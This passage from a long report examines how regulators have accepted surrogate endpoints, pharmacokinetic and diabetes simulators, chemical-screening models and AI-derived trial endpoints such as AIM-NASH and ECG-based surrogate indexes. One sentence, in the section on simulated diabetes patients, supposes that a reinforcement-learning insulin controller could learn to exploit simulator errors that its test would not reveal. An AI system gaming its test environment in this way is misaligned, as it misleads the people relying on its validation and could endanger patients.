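- *Slow review.* The team filed its first formal letter with the FDA in 2018 and its full submission in November 2023. In March 2024 the agency promised a ruling within ten months, as ASBMR (2024), the bone research society that backed the project, announced. The ruling took 21.

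The FDA had reason to be careful about qualifying bone density as an endpoint, because a qualified endpoint applies to every future drug within its scope. But in July 2025, before ruling, it let one company, EnteraBio, use bone density in its pivotal trial.

Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to pass through the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program. The programme, which the agency started in 2007 and Congress formalised in 2016, lets any company use a qualified measure without negotiating afresh. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, found that by July 2025 the programme had accepted 61 projects, only five of them involving surrogates, and had qualified eight biomarkers, none of them a surrogate. The FDA took a median of 14 months to review detailed plans, about twice its target, and teams working on surrogates took a median of 47 months to write theirs.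 By early 2026 the programme had qualified 11 biomarkers, including one surrogate, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*. Qualifying an AI-computed endpoint this way is likely to take years.

### The same endpoint in two cancers

A surrogate that works in one disease may not work in another. The Institute for Progress notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

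The colorectal evidence came from ten older trials of fluorouracil-based chemotherapy, with about 3,000 patients. The correlation between treatment effects on progression and on survival was 0.99, though it fell to 0.74 without one influential trial. In 11 breast cancer trials with nearly 4,000 patients, the correlation was about 0.5, with a wide confidence interval that included zero. The most likely reason for the weaker correlation is that later treatments diluted any early advantage, as they may have done in the bevacizumab trials.

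In colorectal cancer, too, the link between effects on progression and effects on survival weakened as patients gained more options after their first treatment failed. In 22 more recent trials with almost 17,000 patients, effects on progression accounted for only about half of the variation in effects on survival. A surrogate can therefore lose its validity within one disease because care improves.

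### Which conditions matter

Viral load, blood pressure, LDL and bone density have a good deal in common, but a shared feature isn't necessarily a requirement.

| | Viral load | Blood pressure | LDL | Bone density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 16 early ones, with mixed results | More than 100 | 26 of statins alone | 23 in the main analysis |
| Drug classes | One at first, several later | Several | Mainly one, then others | Several, but mostly one type |
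| Harm that the surrogate missed | Drug resistance, toxic effects | Heart failure on doxazosin | Heart attacks on hormone treatment | Strokes on odanacatib |

Surrogates that held up commonly had evidence from *many randomised trials*, but this is not strictly necessary. The FDA accepted HIV viral load although the early trial-level evidence was mixed, because combination treatment was visibly keeping people alive. Few treatments have effects that large, so a company asking for the same exception should have to show a comparable effect. An AI-computed index could be tested across many trials fairly quickly if earlier trials had kept their scans or blood samples, because researchers could score the stored material and compare the scores with the known outcomes.

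Evidence from several drug classes is necessary when the next drug belongs to a new class, as torcetrapib showed, but it doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will hold up. Bone density predicts fractures for at least five kinds of drug but not for fluoride.

All four successes have a known causal path, so it is hard to tell whether a surrogate could hold up without one. A plausible path is not enough, since suppressing extra heartbeats and clearing amyloid had plausible paths too. For the successes, researchers had seen the supposed cause vary in more than one way and the outcome change with it. For example, people who inherit low LDL have fewer heart attacks, and patients who stopped HIV treatment fell ill more often. A prediction that combines hundreds of measurements rarely has a single path that researchers can test this way, so it needs more support from trials.

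*Measuring harms separately* is always necessary, even when the surrogate is valid. Odanacatib raised bone density and prevented fractures almost exactly as the SABRE line predicts, but Merck abandoned it because it increased strokes. In its trial of about 16,000 women, roughly 1.7% of those on the drug had a stroke, against 1.3% on placebo. In a density trial with 250 women in each group, that would be about four strokes against three, a difference too small to detect. A regulator that accepts the smaller trial for effectiveness needs safety data from many more patients, before approval or soon after it.

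*Use within the tested range* is necessary for confidence, although going beyond the range sometimes turns out well. Evolocumab lowered LDL far below the levels in most statin trials and still prevented heart attacks, but its maker learned this by running a trial of more than 27,000 patients. For bone density, the evidence comes mostly from postmenopausal women who had not taken osteoporosis drugs before, and Vilaca and colleagues say the results may not apply to people who have. Many patients in future trials will already have taken one, and a reviewer can check for this by comparing the new trial's patients with those in the old ones.

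## Simulations and analyses regulators already accept in place of tests

With a surrogate endpoint, a company still runs a trial and measures something in the people who take its product. In some areas, regulators have let companies submit a calculation instead of running a study. Their requirements depended largely on how far the calculation went beyond existing measurements. A model interpolates when it predicts results for conditions between tested ones, and extrapolates when it predicts results for conditions outside them. Regulators have also usually wanted a safety margin, the gap between the predicted result and the level at which harm could start.

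### Drug-interaction studies

Liver enzymes, many from a family called CYP, break down most drugs. If a patient takes a second drug that blocks one of these enzymes, the first drug can build up to a toxic level. If the second drug makes the body produce more of the enzyme, the first may be broken down before it works. Companies usually check for this by giving healthy volunteers the first drug alone and then with the second, and comparing the exposure, which reflects how much of the first drug is in the blood and for how long. An exposure ratio of 2 means the second drug doubles the exposure.

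A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model calculates this ratio instead. It treats the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow, with measured organ sizes and enzyme amounts. Laboratory tests of the new drug show how fast each enzyme breaks it down. Li, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review*, counted 245 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024. For 65 of them, companies submitted a PBPK model as important evidence, mostly about drug interactions.

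The FDA at first wanted one clinical study with a drug that blocks the enzyme and another with a drug that boosts it. Later it accepted one study, and it now sometimes accepts none, according to ACRP's *How PBPK Modeling Can Replace Drug-Drug Interaction Studies* (2020). FDA staff also checked the models' accuracy. *Predicting the effect of cytochrome P450 inhibitors on substrate drugs* (Wagner, Pan and colleagues, 2015) compared 15 models from nine companies with 26 clinical studies, whose results the companies had reportedly not used to build the models. The predicted exposure ratio was within a factor of 1.25 of the observed ratio in 21 cases and within a factor of two in all 26.

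European regulators still require one clinical study. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) covers version 19 of the most widely used PBPK software. A company that has tested its drug with a strong inhibitor of an enzyme may use Simcyp to predict the effects of moderate and weak inhibitors of the same enzyme. These effects should lie between zero and the effect the company measured, so the model only interpolates.

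Simcyp's developer first reported that, for ordinary inhibitors, 98% of predictions fell within a factor of two of the observed result and 73% within a factor of 1.25. The agency's reviewers objected that this measure gave small, imprecise studies as much weight as large ones. They and the developer then fitted a statistical model to 220 clinical studies, after removing those the developer had used to tune the software. Simcyp overestimated the exposure ratio by about 6% on average for ordinary inhibitors and 4% for inhibitors that disable the enzyme. Individual predictions varied around those averages by about 18% and 25%, respectively.

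A reviewer can turn these errors into a safety margin. Suppose patients can tolerate a doubling of exposure, and the reviewer wants less than a 5% chance that the true average ratio is above 2. Given these errors, the predicted ratio has to be below roughly 1.6 for ordinary inhibitors and 1.4 for those that disable the enzyme. The European Medicines Agency provides graphs for this calculation and asks companies to justify the chance they accept, based partly on the model risk. The margin protects the average patient. Simcyp seemed to underestimate how much the effect varies between people, so the agency excluded predictions of that variation. It also excluded predictions for people who aren't white, and it requires companies to justify using any newer version of Simcyp.

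### One model, accepted and refused

The FDA accepted some predictions from a single physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model and refused others when it reviewed asciminib, a leukaemia drug from Novartis. Novartis had run interaction studies at 40 mg and used the model to predict the interactions at 80 mg once a day and 200 mg twice a day. The table shows how the model performed at 40 mg, as reported in *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Simulations in Lieu of Clinical Pharmacology Studies* (2025) by Loisios-Konstantinidis, Huth and colleagues, who all work at Novartis.

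| Exposure ratio at 40 mg | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Asciminib, when taken with clarithromycin | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Asciminib, with itraconazole | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Asciminib, with rifampicin | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Asciminib, with imatinib | 1.99 | 2.08 |
| Midazolam, with asciminib | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Warfarin, with asciminib | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Repaglinide, with asciminib | 1.10 | 1.08 |

Some of this agreement is weak evidence because Novartis had adjusted the model to fit. To match the warfarin result, for example, the company had to assume that asciminib blocks the enzyme about 14 times more strongly than laboratory tests suggested.

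The FDA accepted the model's predictions of how higher doses of asciminib affect midazolam, warfarin and repaglinide, and the label includes them. The warfarin prediction is a large extrapolation, since the model predicts 4.14 times the usual warfarin exposure when asciminib is taken at 200 mg twice a day. But an error in that figure matters less because the label tells doctors to avoid combining asciminib with drugs like warfarin if small changes in their level could cause serious harm.

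The FDA didn't accept the model's predictions of how other drugs affect asciminib at higher doses. The body clears asciminib by several routes, and nobody was sure how much each contributes or whether some become saturated. The FDA therefore required a trial after approval with a drug that boosts the enzyme. In that trial, phenytoin reduced exposure to a 200 mg dose by 34%, close to the model's 38%. The FDA's refusal was still reasonable, because the model had predicted a 43% fall with rifampicin and the observed fall was 15%. Novartis estimates that the model replaced at least ten clinical studies.

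Regulators refused other models because they left out a mechanism or had passed only a weak check. Li and colleagues describe a model of the liver drug seladelpar that the FDA accepted for interactions through CYP enzymes. The same model predicted that probenecid, which blocks the transporters that move drugs in and out of cells, would raise seladelpar exposure by 4%, but probenecid doubled it. For the cancer drug inavolisib, the company checked its model against a study with palbociclib. Reviewers simulated an enzyme boost strong enough to halve exposure to midazolam and found that exposure to palbociclib hardly changed, because the body clears palbociclib in several ways. A model that badly underestimated the boost would therefore have passed the same check. The FDA required clinical studies.

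### Pembrolizumab every six weeks

Pembrolizumab (Keytruda) is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Patients originally received 2 mg/kg every three weeks, and later a fixed 200 mg. Its maker, Merck, proposed giving 400 mg every six weeks, the same total amount in half as many visits. Drug levels would be higher just after each infusion and lower just before the next, so the question was whether the peaks would be safe and the troughs high enough to work.

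Early trials had found no difference in lasting tumour responses or in the most serious side effects between 1 and 10 mg/kg every two weeks, according to *Integrating treatment cost reduction strategies and biomarker research to reduce costs*. Merck also had a model of drug levels built on data from 2,993 patients with melanoma or lung cancer in five trials. It predicted that the new schedule would produce drug levels similar to those of the approved schedules, with peaks below those that patients had tolerated at 10 mg/kg.

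European regulators approved the six-week schedule in 2019 based on the modelling. The FDA refused it in February 2020, then granted accelerated approval that April. The added evidence was an early analysis of a trial that Merck had started in May 2019, in which 101 people with advanced melanoma received the new schedule. *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024) reports the later results. Once drug levels had settled, troughs were about 22% lower than on 200 mg every three weeks but 4% higher than on 2 mg/kg every three weeks. Peaks were about 65% lower than on 10 mg/kg every two weeks. Drug levels on the new schedule therefore lay between those produced by doses patients had already taken.

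The trial was a good test of the predicted drug levels but a weak test of effectiveness. Tumours shrank substantially in 50.5% of patients, but with a confidence interval of 40% to 61% and no comparison group, the trial could have missed a moderate loss of benefit. The main reason to expect no loss is still that a wide range of doses had worked equally well. The approval also covered every adult cancer the drug was already approved for, although the model's data came from only two. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work for Merck, say they know of no similar drug whose modelled schedule is backed by clinical data. Regulators had accepted longer dosing intervals for two similar antibodies, nivolumab and atezolizumab, based on modelling.

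### Simulated patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes can't make enough insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor and uses an algorithm to control an insulin pump. In 2008 the FDA let developers test these algorithms in a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova instead of in animals. The simulator uses equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body, which its developers derived from detailed measurements of people after a meal. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, and its simulation of sensor and pump errors.

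The simulator can run a day of treatment in under two seconds, and it lets developers test extreme situations that would be dangerous for a person. But *Diabetes Technology* warns that an algorithm that does well in the simulator may not do well in people, so the simulator is more useful for ruling out bad algorithms than for confirming good ones. The FDA could accept this limit because the simulator replaced only the step before human trials, where doctors still watched the first patients closely.

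The margin was necessary because an algorithm that gave too much insulin at a particular time of day could have passed in the 2008 and 2013 versions. In those versions, a virtual patient's glucose responded identically to the same meal at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, and their glucose often rises before dawn. The 2017 version added both patterns.

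Developers now also use the simulator to test AI controllers. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes an insulin controller based on deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. Its developers tested it on 20 of the 30 virtual patients in an open-source version of the simulator. The FDA's acceptance of the original doesn't necessarily cover such copies. A controller trained and tested in the same simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and the test won't reveal this.

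### Screening chemicals for oestrogen activity

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screens chemicals for effects on hormones. Its first-stage tests for oestrogen activity included two laboratory assays and the uterotrophic test, in which researchers give a chemical to rodents and see whether the uterus grows. Screening thousands of chemicals this way could have taken decades. In 2015 the EPA began accepting a computational model instead of these three tests.

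The model combines results from 18 automated laboratory assays that cover successive steps in how oestrogen acts, from binding to its receptor to switching on genes and making cells multiply. A real oestrogen should give positive results at most of these steps, whereas a chemical that interferes with one type of assay should do so only in that type. The EPA accepted the model for 1,812 chemicals, according to the European *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors*. Laboratories had already tested these chemicals in the assays, so the model didn't rely on predictions from chemical structure.

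*Using in Vitro High Throughput Screening Assays to Identify Potential Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, an early EPA analysis, found that the screening assays predicted the results of older oestrogen receptor assays with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.91. For the uterotrophic test, the figure was 0.89. The agency's evaluation of the final model found 84% to 100% agreement with uterotrophic results, depending on the comparison. The EPA developed and evaluated the model itself, but it also submitted the work for outside peer review.

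*A Curated Database of Rodent Uterotrophic Bioactivity* points out that scientists had been validating such assays with reference chemicals chosen for their activity in other laboratory assays, so a mistake common to all the assays would never show up. The database collects animal results to provide an independent check. A shared mistake is plausible because cells in a dish often can't convert a chemical into the forms it takes in the body, so the assays could miss a chemical that becomes oestrogenic only after the liver has processed it. Missing such a chemical matters more than a false alarm, which leads to further testing.

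### Aircraft seats, reactor cooling and biosimilars

US rules require new airliner seats to withstand a crash test at 16 times the force of gravity, with a dummy on board. A manufacturer may instead use "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat". If it changes the legs of a seat that has already passed, for example, it can simulate the crash on a computer, provided that its model has reproduced the original test closely enough to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration. The simulated dummy must stay within the same injury limits. The rule allows simulation to replace tests for small changes to a tested design, but not for a completely new kind of seat.

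Reactor safety requires extrapolating further from tests. If a large cooling pipe breaks, emergency pumps must flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat. Nobody can test this by breaking a pipe in a commercial reactor, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on computer codes, and the calculated temperature of the tubes must not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C). Researchers checked the codes against experiments at several scales. The largest experiments with a nuclear core took place at LOFT, a reactor the US government built in Idaho for this purpose. LOFT produced up to 50 megawatts of heat, while a commercial reactor can produce more than 3,000.

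The commission first dealt with this gap by requiring pessimistic assumptions. For instance, companies had to assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. Since 1988 the commission has also accepted realistic calculations, if the company quantifies their uncertainty and shows that the reactor is very likely to stay below the limit. It could allow this because years of experiments had shown how large the calculations' errors were.

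The FDA used to expect companies to run a trial comparing a biosimilar's effectiveness with the original drug's. It has concluded that this trial is often less informative than laboratory analysis, and in draft guidance from October 2025 it proposed that companies could usually skip the trial. They would still have to analyse both products thoroughly in the laboratory, show that they produce similar drug levels in people, and check for immune reactions. Scientists would also have to understand how the features measured in the laboratory affect the drug's action.

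An effectiveness trial can miss a difference between a drug and its copy. If tumours respond equally well to a wide range of pembrolizumab doses, for example, a half-strength copy might do as well as the original in a trial, but a laboratory test would detect the difference. This argument for laboratory tests depends on measuring the copy itself, and it applies only when the original drug has already worked in patients.

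### What carries over to learned models

Most of these models are based on known equations, which learned AI models lack, but some of the regulators' requirements apply equally well to both.

- *Test data that could expose a bad model.* Simcyp's developer removed the studies used for tuning, while the check on inavolisib would have passed a model that was badly wrong. A reviewer can ask how a deliberately poor model would score on the same test.
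- *Some measurement of the new product.* Every case had at least laboratory data on the product itself or a test of a close relative. None of them supports approving a new drug based only on records of patients who took other drugs.
- *A fixed version.* If a company retrains a model, it should have to repeat the comparison with data.
- *Access for the regulator.* FDA reviewers put their own pessimistic values into companies' interaction models. The agency's clinical pharmacology office has more than 270 staff, according to the FDA's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), and they could do the same with an AI model only if companies submit one that they can run.

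Known equations gave the FDA some reason to trust a prediction for a dose five times higher than the one tested, and gave nuclear regulators a reason to apply results from a small reactor to a large one. A learned model offers no comparable reason to expect a relationship to continue outside its data. It is also harder to tell when a learned model is extrapolating. A reviewer can easily see whether a drug dose lies between two tested doses. But when a model uses hundreds of inputs, a patient can be ordinary on each one and still have a combination absent from the model's training data.

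Errors in a learned model are also harder to trace, because its parts usually don't correspond to anything researchers can measure separately. When a PBPK model's prediction fails, researchers can check each part against measurements, such as the share of a drug that one enzyme breaks down, although Novartis never fully explained its error with rifampicin.

A margin calculated from past errors applies to new predictions only if there are enough comparable cases. Simcyp was checked against 220 interaction studies, which are short and involve few people. A model that predicts five-year survival would need many completed trials, and each new check would take years.

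Equation-based models can fail too, as the seladelpar model and the early diabetes simulator did because they left out something that happens in the body. A model trained on continuous glucose records from real patients might have picked up the daily rhythms without anyone having to add them. It is therefore reasonable to trust a learned model as much as an equation-based one within the range of its data, if it has passed equally demanding tests there, but less outside that range. Developers can also combine the two. Li and colleagues suggest using machine learning to estimate the inputs of PBPK models. This would keep the known equations, and a laboratory could often check the AI's estimates.

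## AI predictions used as trial endpoints

In most of the cases above, a calculation replaced a study. A company can also run a full randomised trial and use AI only to produce the endpoint. The AI can read an endpoint that regulators already accept, such as scarring in a liver biopsy, or predict an outcome that is years away, such as heart failure. Software that reads an accepted endpoint needs to be as accurate as a specialist. A prediction must be accurate too, and it must change by the right amount when a drug changes the patient's risk.

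### Reading liver biopsies

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH) is a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death. Companies test drugs for it by comparing biopsies taken before and during treatment. A pathologist grades each biopsy for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen or "ballooned" cells (0 to 2) and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4). The FDA considers improvements in these grades reasonably likely to predict benefit, so they can support accelerated approval.

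*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) found that two pathologists reading the same biopsy agreed on the inflammation grade 45% of the time and on the fibrosis stage 62% of the time. Companies compensate for this disagreement with larger trials or panels of readers.

AIM-NASH, a tool from the company PathAI, grades images of the biopsy slides, and a pathologist then reviews its grades. PathAI trained it on scores from ten expert liver pathologists. Pulaski and colleagues, many of whom worked for PathAI, tested it on 1,481 cases from four completed trials. They compared its grades with those of an expert panel in which two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

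| Agreement with the expert panel | Single pathologist | Pathologist using AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 |

AIM-NASH helped most with the two features that pathologists find hardest to grade. On the other two, fibrosis and fat, a second panel that graded the same biopsies agreed with the first slightly more (0.72 and 0.75) than a pathologist using AIM-NASH did, although the gap was within the margin the study allowed.

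The European Medicines Agency qualified AIM-NASH in early 2025, and in December it became the first AI tool the FDA had qualified for drug development. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers only the current, locked version, used by one central pathologist with one model of scanner. Major changes, such as retraining the tool on a lot of new data, may require a new qualification. The FDA (2025) says pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation and can accept or reject each of the tool's scores.

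The validation data suggest that the software would still largely determine the scores. Pathologists disagreed with it by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, but under the study's rules only a disagreement of two grades or more could change a score, and those occurred in less than 2% of cases. A one-stage improvement in fibrosis is a common endpoint in MASH trials, so a one-stage error can cause a patient who didn't respond to be counted as one who did. A reviewer should ask how large a disagreement must be to change a score in the company's trial.

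PathAI also submitted reanalyses of finished trials in which the software worked without a pathologist. In a trial of pegbelfermin, significantly more patients improved on the drug than on placebo according to the software, but not according to the pathologist. In an early trial of resmetirom, which later won accelerated approval, the software and two pathologists all found a benefit. In a trial of semaglutide, the software found smaller effects at low doses than the pathologists had. The EMA concluded that the tool makes results clearer without adding bias, and the fact that the software didn't always favour the drug supports this. But the pegbelfermin result doesn't show whether the software detected a real improvement or an irrelevant change in the tissue.

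*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based End Points* (Kadakia and Krumholz, NEJM AI, 2026) discusses such tools. Dean and colleagues cite it for the argument that AI can reduce bias in human measurement when it measures a feature reliably. The validation of AIM-NASH supports this argument for inflammation and ballooning. However, reading the biopsy better doesn't make it a better surrogate. Longer trials of MASH drugs with accelerated approval still have to establish whether lower grades lead to fewer liver transplants and deaths.

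### New measurements from old images

Software that reads an accepted endpoint can often measure something new from the same image. AIM-NASH's developers also built a version that scores fibrosis on a continuous scale, which can detect changes too small to move a patient to another stage. *Applications and challenges of utilizing digital pathology and AI-enabled workflows* describes a phase 2 trial of semaglutide in which AI and pathologists produced similar grades, but only the AI's continuous score detected a reduction in fibrosis.

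This could be a real benefit that the coarse grades missed, or a change too small to matter to patients. AIM-NASH's agreement with the expert panel can't settle the question, because pathologists don't produce a continuous score to compare with AIM-NASH's. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the continuous scores strongly predicted which patients with advanced fibrosis would get worse. That is only a patient-level association, so it doesn't validate the score as a surrogate.

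In cancer trials, radiologists usually follow the RECIST criteria, under which they measure up to five tumours in one dimension. Two radiologists read each scan and a third resolves disagreements. *Leveraging AI-Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools on Radiological Images* (Andrews, Arul and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could first assist these readers and later replace one of them. The paper treats new measures, such as total tumour volume, as new endpoints, which a company must validate for a specific context of use.

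In CROWN, a phase 3 cancer trial, an AI system measured the volume of patients' brain tumours. It agreed closely with the independent reviewers on the standard criteria, which supports using it to read scans. Early shrinkage in the brain also predicted how long patients went before their cancer progressed elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence-enabled early intracranial volumetric response predicts systemic progression-free survival* proposes this shrinkage as a possible early surrogate, subject to larger studies. The surrogate would need trial-level evidence from many trials.

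If an error in a trial endpoint leads to a drug's approval, it affects everyone who later takes the drug. Andrews and colleagues argue that endpoint errors are much less risky than errors in treating a patient because the endpoint doesn't directly affect anyone's care, but that is true only for the people in the trial.

### The surrogate index

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang described a general way to predict long-term effects in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome that combines several short-term measurements. It works as follows:

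1. Collect records of past patients that include both the early measurements and the long-term outcome. Train a model to predict the outcome from the measurements.
2. Run a new trial just long enough to take the early measurements.
3. Apply the model to every patient in the trial, average the predictions in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

If the model's average predicted risk of heart failure within five years is 15% in the drug group and 18% in the control group, the estimated effect is a reduction of three percentage points, even though the trial has not followed patients for five years.

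The method's main advantage over a single surrogate is that it combines many measurements. A drug may act through blood pressure, cholesterol and inflammation, and a model that includes all three can capture more of its effect than any one of them. Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The result is encouraging, but early employment resembles later employment more closely than most short-term medical measurements resemble survival.

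*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe et al., 2026) explains why the index is awkward as an official trial endpoint. Some factors affect both the early measurements and the outcome. For instance, frail patients may have both a high level of some blood marker and a high risk of death, so a model that uses only the marker may predict that a drug saves lives when it only lowers the marker. To avoid this, the index also includes patient characteristics from before treatment, such as age. Regulators generally don't accept endpoints that depend on these characteristics, because companies also use them to select trial participants and could choose patients who make the estimated effect look larger.

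Margueritte and colleagues instead build a score only from measurements taken after treatment starts. They fit the score so that treatment effects on it match the estimated effects on the outcome for different kinds of patient, and they fix it before the trial. In their experiments, the score predicted the effect on the outcome better than established methods. Like any surrogate, it misses effects that bypass its measurements.

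### The case for AI-built surrogates

Katherine Baicker, a health economist, and Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher, argue for using the surrogate index in drug trials in *AI Will Accelerate Drug Discovery by Accelerating Clinical Evidence*, a 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum. According to Shaywitz's summary in *AI in Practice* (2026), they argue that ordinary surrogates fail because researchers choose markers they believe cause the disease, and are often wrong about the causes. Baicker and Obermeyer would instead train AI on data that hospitals already collect, including electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. The AI would predict the probability of a long-term outcome, and this probability "shifts proportionally to a drug's true treatment effect".

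The record of failed surrogates gives this argument some support. An index that included blood pressure, for example, would at least have counted the rise in blood pressure torcetrapib caused against the drug. But a company would have to prove the proportional shift, and accurate prediction doesn't prove it.

The most relevant evidence comes from a model that uses ECGs to detect when a drug blocks hERG, a channel that helps the heart reset between beats. Blocking it can cause fatal arrhythmias, and *The reinvention of medicine with AI* attributes 30% of drug withdrawals between 1990 and 2006 to this problem. The paper's model, by Obermeyer and Gossen, also recognised blockers that weren't in its training data. In a randomised trial of 22 healthy volunteers, who each took four drugs and a placebo, its estimates of blocking followed the amount of drug in the blood. This is a good test because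 it checks the model's response to drugs, some of them new to it. But it covers a known mechanism that acts within hours, so it is weak evidence on whether a model can predict a drug's effect on deaths years later.

Another of their examples is weaker. An ECG model's predicted risk of sudden death changed in patients who started GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, and the change had almost no correlation with weight loss. Obermeyer and Gossen conclude that the drugs reduce sudden deaths through a mechanism other than weight loss. However, the drugs might alter ECGs in a way that makes the model's predictions inaccurate, and only a count of actual deaths could rule that out. Both presenters work for Dandelion Health, which has published AI-based estimates of these drugs' benefits for the heart.

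Shaywitz calls the approach promising but unproven. In his view, its first practical use would be to help companies abandon weak drugs early, and FDA acceptance would be harder to get. A company misled by a wrong prediction would mainly lose money or drop a good drug, but an FDA approval based on one could expose many patients to a useless or harmful drug.

### Which assumptions a company can test

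Dean and colleagues go further than the surrogate index by using AI predictions to estimate a treatment effect without a control group. They train a model on untreated patients and apply it to each treated patient's ECGs from before and after treatment. If the two ECGs are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so that both predictions refer to the same date. The difference between the predictions is the estimated effect, which they show is correct if the model is perfect and six assumptions hold.

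| Assumption | What it means here | Can a company test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The treatment is one well-defined thing, and the data show what it does | No |
| Positivity | Any ECG from a treated patient could also occur in the training data | Yes, by comparing the two sets of ECGs |
| Markov sufficiency | A patient's latest ECG contains everything useful in earlier ones | Yes, by adding an earlier ECG and checking whether predictions improve |
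| Baseline sufficiency | The ECG from before treatment predicts the untreated outcome as well as a later one would | Yes, in untreated patients |
| Comparability | Without treatment, the same ECG means the same risk in both sets of patients | No |
| Surrogacy | After treatment, the same ECG still means the same risk | No |

Surrogacy is a version of the last Prentice criterion, which requires the treatment's whole effect on the clinical outcome to pass through the surrogate. A company could pass all three tests and still misjudge a drug that damages the heart without changing the ECG.

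A randomised control group shows what happens without the drug, so the two sufficiency assumptions are unnecessary. The surrogate index still requires comparability and surrogacy. Dean and colleagues think the index is better suited to clinical trials, while their own method is better suited to monitoring long-term side effects, where a good control group may not exist. A company that has already randomised its patients would therefore gain little from discarding the control group.

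### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Dean and colleagues used a simulation to show that a model's accuracy is weak evidence of surrogacy. In the simulation, a disease's outcome depends on two factors, and the treatment changes only the first. They trained models on 20,000 untreated patients, varying how precisely the data recorded each factor, and then estimated the treatment's effect in 5,000 treated patients. Their equations imply a true effect of about 0.66.

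| Data on the factor the treatment changes | Data on the other factor | R-squared of predictions | Error in estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 0.169 | −0.533 |
| Poor | Perfect | 0.514 | −0.529 |
| Perfect | Poor | 0.515 | −0.010 |
| Good | Perfect | 0.807 | −0.217 |
| Perfect | Good | 0.807 | −0.010 |

The models in the second and third rows predict outcomes equally well. However, one underestimates the treatment's effect by about four-fifths, while the other is almost exactly right because only its data include a precise measurement of the factor that the treatment changes. The second model has three times the R-squared of the first but estimates the effect no better. The fourth model predicts outcomes much more accurately than the third but estimates the effect considerably worse.

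All the errors in this simulation make a useful treatment look weaker, which would mostly hurt the company. If the treatment had done harm through the poorly recorded factor, the same models would have missed most of it.

A study of real patients found something similar. Anthracyclines and trastuzumab are breast cancer drugs that increase the risk of heart failure, probably through different mechanisms. Anthracyclines cause largely permanent structural damage, while trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway, and its effects are thought to be reversible. Dean and colleagues trained a model on about 491,000 ECGs from the University of California, San Francisco, to predict heart failure, leaving out patients who had taken either drug. If one patient developed heart failure and another didn't, the model ranked the first as riskier about 85% of the time.

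The next analysis used ECGs from 644 patients on anthracyclines and 195 on trastuzumab. The testable assumptions seemed to hold, since the treated patients' ECGs overlapped with the training data and adding an earlier or later ECG hardly changed the model's accuracy. Even so, the model was a better surrogate for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab at the same hospital, because its predictions came closer to the conventional estimate of the drug's effect. The likely reason is that anthracyclines cause permanent damage, which shows up on an ECG more clearly than the reversible change in signalling caused by trastuzumab.

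The conventional estimates came from medical records, with breast cancer patients on other treatments as controls. Nobody knows the drugs' true effects in these patients, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in the conventional estimates.

### Correcting predictions with measured outcomes

If researchers measure the real outcome in some of the trial's patients, they can correct the model's average error. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, called prediction-powered inference, in the journal Science in 2023. For one group of patients, the formula is:

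*corrected average = average prediction for patients without a measured outcome + average of (measured outcome − prediction) for patients with one*

The second term is the model's average error in that group. Suppose researchers measure outcomes in 500 randomly chosen patients in each group of a large trial and use the model's predictions for the rest.

| | Drug | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
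| Average predicted risk | 14% | 20% | 6 points |
| Average error among measured patients | +3 points | +1 point | |
| Corrected risk | 17% | 21% | 4 points |

The model underestimated risk in both groups, but more so in the drug group, which made the drug's benefit look 50% larger than it was. Equal errors would have cancelled out. Researchers therefore need to estimate the error separately in each group, because measuring it only in past patients, or only in the control group, wouldn't reveal the difference.

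Dean and colleagues, who have no control group, use a version with three terms:

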